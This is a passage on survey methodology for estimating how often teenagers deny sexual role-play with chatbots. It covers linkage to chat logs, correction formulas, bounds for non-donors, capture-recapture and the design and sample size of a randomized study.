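Test accounts can't show whether teenagers answer a survey honestly, but linkage can. In a linkage study, some respondents let researchers compare their answers with their chat logs for the same period. Suppose that 1,000 of the invented teenagers, chosen at random, agree. As in the survey with joke answers, half of the affected teenagers deny their sexual role-play and 3% of the others falsely claim it:

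| | Role-play in log | No role-play in log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in survey | 40 | 28 | 68 |
| No in survey | 40 | 892 | 932 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The survey question has a sensitivity of 40 ÷ 80, or 50%, and a specificity of 892 ÷ 920, or 97%. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses these two rates to correct the full survey's 6.8% to the true 8%. If the linked sample were truly random, the correction would be unnecessary, because the logs alone show that 80 of the 1,000 linked teenagers role-played. The correction helps when linked teenagers role-play more or less often than the rest but answer just as honestly.

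The logs must also be complete. If a quarter of the 80 affected teenagers had role-played only on another app, their logs would show no role-play, and the corrected estimate would be 6%.

The closest precedent concerns adults and a less sensitive behavior, using a chatbot to help complete paid studies on the website Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,500 Prolific participants to a direct question or a double list experiment. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI on a study. The list experiment's estimate was 14.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Among 408 other participants, all weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories, 68.4% had used AI on a study.

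The direct question's sensitivity can't be calculated as 11.3 ÷ 68.4, or 17%, because the two groups contain different people. About 63% of the survey sample used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used AI on a study, the rate for the whole sample would be at least about 43%, still far above either survey estimate.

Fear probably doesn't explain most of this gap, since hiding individual answers made little difference. The histories covered up to three years, and many people may have forgotten a single occasion. Only 13.5% of the donors had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their submissions. Classifier errors also add up. Donors who had used ChatGPT while working on a study had done so on 39 studies on average. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of such studies, a donor with 39 would have an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. Both problems would be much smaller over a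 30-day period.

Companies can link survey answers to chat logs without asking anyone to upload a file. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI linked 4,076 responses from a pop-up survey inside ChatGPT to users' accounts, and classifiers labelled the conversations without anyone reading them. The researchers then compared how people described their use with how they actually used the chatbot. A company could use the same method to measure how often teenagers deny interactions that appear in their logs. But a teenager who fears losing an account may lie more readily to the company than to an outside researcher, so the resulting sensitivity would apply only to the company's own survey.

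### Teenagers who refuse to share their logs

Most people don't complete a data donation. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data but only a third of those did, or about 27% overall. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated their ChatGPT histories, also 27%. The researchers later asked those 767 for their Prolific records as well. The 425 who sent them had used ChatGPT about as much as those who declined. This is only mildly reassuring about whether donors resemble non-donors, because everyone in the comparison had already shared their chats.

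The teenagers who agree to share their chat logs are probably the least afraid. A girl who has just denied sexual role-play has a strong reason not to share the log that would contradict her. Suppose the 10,000 invented teenagers share logs at the rates used earlier for donated chats, one in ten of those who falsely answered no and one in five of everyone else. Among the 9,324 who answered no, 1,825 share their logs, and 40 of these logs (2.2%) contain role-play. Researchers can't tell from these logs what the other 7,499 did.

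Researchers can deal with this by calculating the prevalence under different assumptions about the 7,499:

| Assumed share with role-play among those who answered no and refused | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| The same as among those who shared logs (2.2%) | 6.0% |
| Twice as high | 7.7% |
| Three times as high | 9.3% |
| Five times as high | 12.6% |
| All | 79.4% |

The first and last rows give bounds that need no assumption about refusers, but they are too far apart to be useful. If teenagers with something to hide are more likely to refuse, the lower bound rises to 6.0%. The upper bound still depends on the researcher's judgement. In this example, the true share among refusers is 4.8%, about 2.2 times the share among those who shared logs. A researcher who assumed it was at most three times as high would get a range of 6.0% to 9.3%, which includes the true overall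 figure of 8%. With a limit of twice as high, the range would end just below 8%.

An experiment could provide evidence about how much teenagers who refuse linkage are hiding. The researcher could randomly offer some teenagers an easier kind of linkage, in which software on their device sends only a randomised yes or no. If more of them agreed, and a larger share of those who agreed had denied interactions that appeared in their logs, those who still refused would probably be hiding even more. A larger payment might also persuade more teenagers, but it could pressure minors to expose something private.

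### Matching two lists of cases

Capture-recapture is another way to estimate how many cases every source has missed. Biologists use it to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of a second catch is marked. With two lists of affected teenagers, the formula is

total cases = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both

Suppose 800 teenagers have had sexual role-play with a companion chatbot. A survey identifies 400 of them and a company's records identify 200, with 100 on both lists. Half of the company's cases also appear in the survey, which suggests that the survey found half of all cases. The estimated total is therefore 400 × 200 ÷ 100 = 800, which is correct.

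That reasoning requires the two lists to be independent, which is unlikely here. A boy who is frightened of his parents may deny role-play in the survey and also give the chatbot a false age, so that the company counts him as an adult. If the same fearless teenagers make up most of both lists, the overlap might be 150, and the estimate would fall to 533. Heavy users could have the opposite effect, since they are easy to find in logs and may be more likely to lie in a survey. The researcher can't tell from two lists which effect is larger. A third list would help, but the researcher would have to identify the same people in it.

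Anonymous surveys also prevent researchers from counting the overlap, because no one can tell whether a respondent and a chatbot account belong to the same person. The Human Line Project removed identifying details before it shared its reports, so Morrin and colleagues couldn't have matched them to another list. Errors in the matching or the lists also distort the estimate. If the researcher fails to recognise 20 of the 100 teenagers on both lists, the estimate rises to 1,000. If the matching is correct but the 276 joke answers remain on the survey list, it rises to 1,352.

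### A combined study and its size

A better study would build the comparisons in from the start. Researchers would fix one written definition, such as sexual role-play with a chatbot in the past 30 days, whichever side began it. They would use it both to word the question and to code the logs, and would name the apps it covers. They would then randomly assign teenagers to three groups:

| Group | How teenagers answer | Number of teenagers |
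|---|---|---|
| Direct | An ordinary online form | 2,800 |
| Private | The same question through headphones, with no record of names | 2,800 |
| Indirect | The crosswise model, using a friend's birthday | 9,400 |

The first two groups are large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 50% to 75%. With 3% joke answers in both groups, that rise would increase the share of yeses from 6.8% to 8.8%. The crosswise group must be much larger because the birthday question and the correction for random ticking add noise. With 9,400 teenagers, its standard error would be about 1.3 points, small enough for an 80% chance of detecting the 4 points that direct questions miss.

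Every group would also get the placebo question about Antarctica, in the same format as the role-play question, to measure joking, guessing and random ticking. The crosswise group should complete a practice question, as Sehgal and colleagues required of everyone in their list experiment.

After the survey, researchers would ask the direct group to share their logs for the same 30 days. Asking earlier might change the answers, although the American teenagers who denied using cocaine did so knowing that researchers would test their hair. Researchers could ask the private group only if they could link logs to answers without names, for example with a code on the teenager's own device. They should not ask the crosswise group, because a log would reveal the answer that the birthday question is meant to hide. Before reading any logs, the team must decide what to do if one contains a suicide plan.

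If 27% of the direct group agreed to share their chat logs, researchers would have about 750 logs, including around 60 with role-play if affected teenagers were as willing as others. The standard error would then be about 6.5 points for the question's sensitivity and about 2 points for the corrected prevalence. Fear would probably reduce the number of affected teenagers who agree, and requiring a parent's permission would reduce it further, so the study should publish bounds as well as the corrected figure.

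The three groups total 15,000 teenagers, nearly three times as many as the JED Foundation surveyed. Recruiting through schools would require even more, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another. If each answer therefore provided only two thirds as much information, the study would need 22,500. A team that could recruit only about 5,600 should drop the crosswise group and keep the other two. With a third of that sample, about 1,900 teenagers, the crosswise group would have a standard error of 3 points and could easily miss the underreporting it was meant to detect.
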